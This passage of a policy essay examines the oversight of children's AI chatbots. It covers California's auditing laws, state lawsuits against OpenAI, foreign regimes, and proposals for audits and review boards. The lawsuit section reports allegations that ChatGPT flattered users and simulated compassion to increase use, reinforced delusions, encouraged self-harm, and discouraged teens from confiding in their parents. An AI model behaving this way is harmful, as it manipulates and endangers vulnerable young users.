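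The auditor reports whether the vendor has adopted and followed the required policies, which doesn't fully establish whether children are safe. The vendor chooses and pays the auditor. CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) describes a companion law meant to keep auditors honest. It sets up a public register, bars auditors from seeking a job with a company while they audit it, and forbids interests that would impair their independence. An earlier draft would also have barred them from taking a job there for a year after the audit. The state can remove an auditor who breaks the rules from the register, but registering seems to require only information and a fee, not a test of competence.

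A third law, SB 813, sets up independent verification organisations that must show expertise. The framework is voluntary, according to the California State Senate. OpenAI supported both auditing laws, while the Business Software Alliance, a trade association, objected that California was creating its own regime before national and international standards were settled (Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026)).

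SB 1119 contains two versions of its audit section, and the shorter one applies because AB 1405 became law. That version doesn't require the lead auditor to sign under penalty of perjury, although the requirement still appears in the bill's official digest.

Outsiders will see little of the results. The vendor sends the attorney general a summary within 30 business days and posts a "high-level" one on its website within 90 days. The attorney general can ask for the full report only for cause, and must keep it confidential. In July the bill still provided for yearly audits, a yearly public report and access to anonymised audit data for researchers, but all three have since been removed. Cost may be one reason, since the state Senate's appropriations committee had expected the public report to be a major yearly expense.

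| Safeguard | Paediatric research | SB 1119 |
|---|---|---|
| Approval beforehand | An ethics board must approve the study | The vendor assesses its own product and may then release it |
| What the reviewer asks | Are the risks justified, and will the researchers seek assent and permission? | Has the vendor adopted and followed the required policies? |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The institution or sponsor | The vendor |
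| Monitoring | Yearly review of riskier studies, and often a committee that watches the results | An audit every two years |
| Reports of harm | Researchers must report unanticipated problems promptly | Anyone may complain to the vendor or, from 2028, to the attorney general; the vendor need not report a death to the state |
| Power to stop | The board can suspend or end the study | A court can issue an order after a violation |
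| Public results | Many clinical trials must publish results; boards' discussions stay private | A summary on the vendor's website |

Oversight of research is not really better than oversight of vendors in how reviewers are chosen, and research review boards are hardly more open. The large differences are in how harm is reported and stopped. Suppose a vendor's assessment finds that long conversations weaken its chatbot's response to suicidal adolescents. The vendor adds a filter, decides that this is reasonable mitigation, and releases the product. No one outside the company has to learn of the problem until an audit. If an adolescent dies before then, the vendor must preserve the chat and try to tell a parent, but it does not have to tell anyone who could withdraw the product.

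### Suing after the harm

Public prosecutors can seek up to $5,000 per affected child for a negligent violation of SB 1119 and $15,000 for an intentional one. Of these prosecutors, only the attorney general can ask for a court order. Children who suffer actual harm, or their parents, can also sue over violations of most of the safety duties, seeking damages and a court order. They must show more than $1,000 of loss if the harm is financial, and serious distress if it is emotional. Legislators dropped punitive damages from the bill.

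Eight other states have sued OpenAI without waiting for special laws. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each filed suit in their own state's courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be too agreeable and to simulate compassion so that people would trust it and use it for longer. They also claim that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, gave dangerous medical advice and sometimes encouraged people to harm themselves or others, while OpenAI misled consumers about its safety. Levy's *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults* (2026) reports Arizona's further claim that ChatGPT at times discouraged adolescents from telling parents or friends what they had told the chatbot.

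The states want civil penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. They sued separately so that each could rely on its own consumer-protection law, and Nebraska's attorney general wants Nebraska parents on the jury (Opsahl, *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT*, 2026). All the attorneys general except Arizona's are Republicans. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) reports dozens of earlier private suits and one by British Columbia. Florida was the first state to sue, in June, and also named OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as a defendant (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, 2026).

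OpenAI replied that no system can be perfect and that it has protections for adolescents that many competitors lack, including parental controls and break reminders. It told Levy that adolescents spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT on average, and that nearly nine in ten adolescent users use it for learning, information, skills or productivity. Even if both figures are accurate, they don't address the states' complaint, which concerns a minority of conversations that go badly wrong. OpenAI's request for rules that apply to the whole industry, "not just one company", is more persuasive, because an order against ChatGPT would not bind other companies' companion apps.

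Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, quoted Altman as saying that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits, and said she refused to accept this. Research ethics also permits some risk in every trial, but it requires researchers to get the agreement of people who do not profit from the study.

Lawsuits can force a company to hand over internal records, which no American regulator now does routinely. But they are slow. Forty-two attorneys general sued Meta in 2023 over harm to young users, and the company settled with nearly every state only in August 2026, for $18 billion and stronger protections. A child who was 11 when the case began was about 14 by then. A vendor can also weaken a deception claim by disclosing its product's dangers and selling it anyway.

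### Congress and other countries

Congress does not appear to have passed a law on chatbot safety for children. Kansas Attorney General Kris Kobach told reporters in October that members had introduced over 150 AI bills and that most had not had a committee vote (Opsahl). Besides the GUARD Act, the main proposals include the AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill that would let people sue AI companies under product-liability law, and the SAFE BOTS Act, a House bill focused on notices and breaks for minors. Neither would create a body that approves chatbots before children use them.

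Other governments rely more on regulators. In Britain, the Online Safety Act requires services to assess their risks to children, and the regulator Ofcom can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. But Ofcom explained in an open letter in November 2024 that the Act covers a chatbot only in certain cases, such as when it searches the web or lets users share what it produces. The government promised in February 2026 to extend the Act's duties on illegal content to all chatbots. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that exploit a child's age in ways likely to cause significant harm, but an ordinary chatbot needs no approval. In Australia, industry codes that the eSafety Commissioner registered in September 2025 require companion chatbots to keep children away from sexual and self-harm content, with penalties of up to A$49.5 million. China comes closest to requiring approval in advance.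 Its 2023 measures on generative AI require many public services to pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the authorities, and require vendors to prevent minors from becoming dependent. Draft rules from December 2025 would require a guardian's consent before a chatbot offers a minor emotional companionship. But China built its reviews largely to control political content, so they are a poor model for protecting a child's access to information.

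### Three proposals

Vendor self-assessment is the cheapest and quickest option. The vendor knows its own system and can test an update the same afternoon. It can also adopt a strict rule for blocking a release. For example, it could run 3,000 scripted conversations in which a user who claims to be 13 invites romance, and hold back the release if the chatbot flirts in even one. If the chatbot never flirts, the true rate in such conversations is probably below 1 in 1,000. But the vendor can drop the rule when a release is late, and internal review has already failed at Meta. Publishing the rule beforehand would help, because a company that then broke it could face a claim of deception.

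Since 2008, American law has required manufacturers to have children's products tested for physical safety by an accredited outside laboratory before selling them. The requirement covers the paint on a talking bear but not its conversation. Illinois passed a law in July that requires yearly outside audits of the largest AI developers (StateScoop, *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors*, 2026). Auditors may check only paperwork, however. The French company PIP filled breast implants with industrial silicone for years while an outside inspection body certified its quality procedures.

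An auditor of chatbots should test the live product with scripts that the vendor hasn't seen, including long conversations. A public agency could assign the auditors and collect the fees, so that no vendor picks its own. The stopping rule might give a vendor 14 days to repair the fault if more than 2% of test conversations with signs of suicidal intent end without an offer of human help. A vendor that misses this deadline would lose its certificate, and app stores and schools could no longer offer the product to minors. The 2% is an example, and a regulator should set the figure after seeing how well the best products do.

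A board with the power to refuse approval would be the strongest check. It could ask whether a feature benefits children enough to justify its risks, which neither of the other arrangements requires anyone to answer. It would also be slow and might be too cautious, given how often the chairs of ethics boards disagreed about ordinary procedures. American courts are very reluctant to let officials license speech in advance, so a board that vetted a general assistant might not survive a lawsuit. A board for therapy chatbots would be easier to defend in court, because the FDA already decides whether many medical devices may be sold.

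Such a board should borrow the definition of an unanticipated problem. It would suspend a feature for minors while it investigated a death or serious injury if the event was unexpected, the transcript suggested that the chatbot may have contributed, and other children faced the same danger. The board could not suspend a product after every user's death, because at the national suicide rate, roughly 50 or more of an app's million adolescent users would die by suicide each year even if the app had no effect.

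The board could also require a comparison group, as the FEAST trial had. Suppose a vendor wants to add a new kind of memory to a chatbot used by 200,000 adolescents. The board lets a random half have it first. If 0.15% of adolescents show explicit signs of suicidal planning in an ordinary week, each half should produce about 150 cases. An excess of 50 in the group with memory would arise by chance in fewer than one week in 200, and the board would pause the feature. The excess might only mean that adolescents confide more in a chatbot that remembers them, so clinicians would have to read a sample of the conversations before anyone decided whether to end the trial.

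Published self-assessment is probably enough for a tutor that only teaches fractions. General assistants and talking toys need outside auditors, because their failures appear in long conversations that vendors have little reason to publicise. The case for a review board is strongest for therapy chatbots and any persona that acts as a child's friend, where the risk is more than minimal and the benefit is still unproven.
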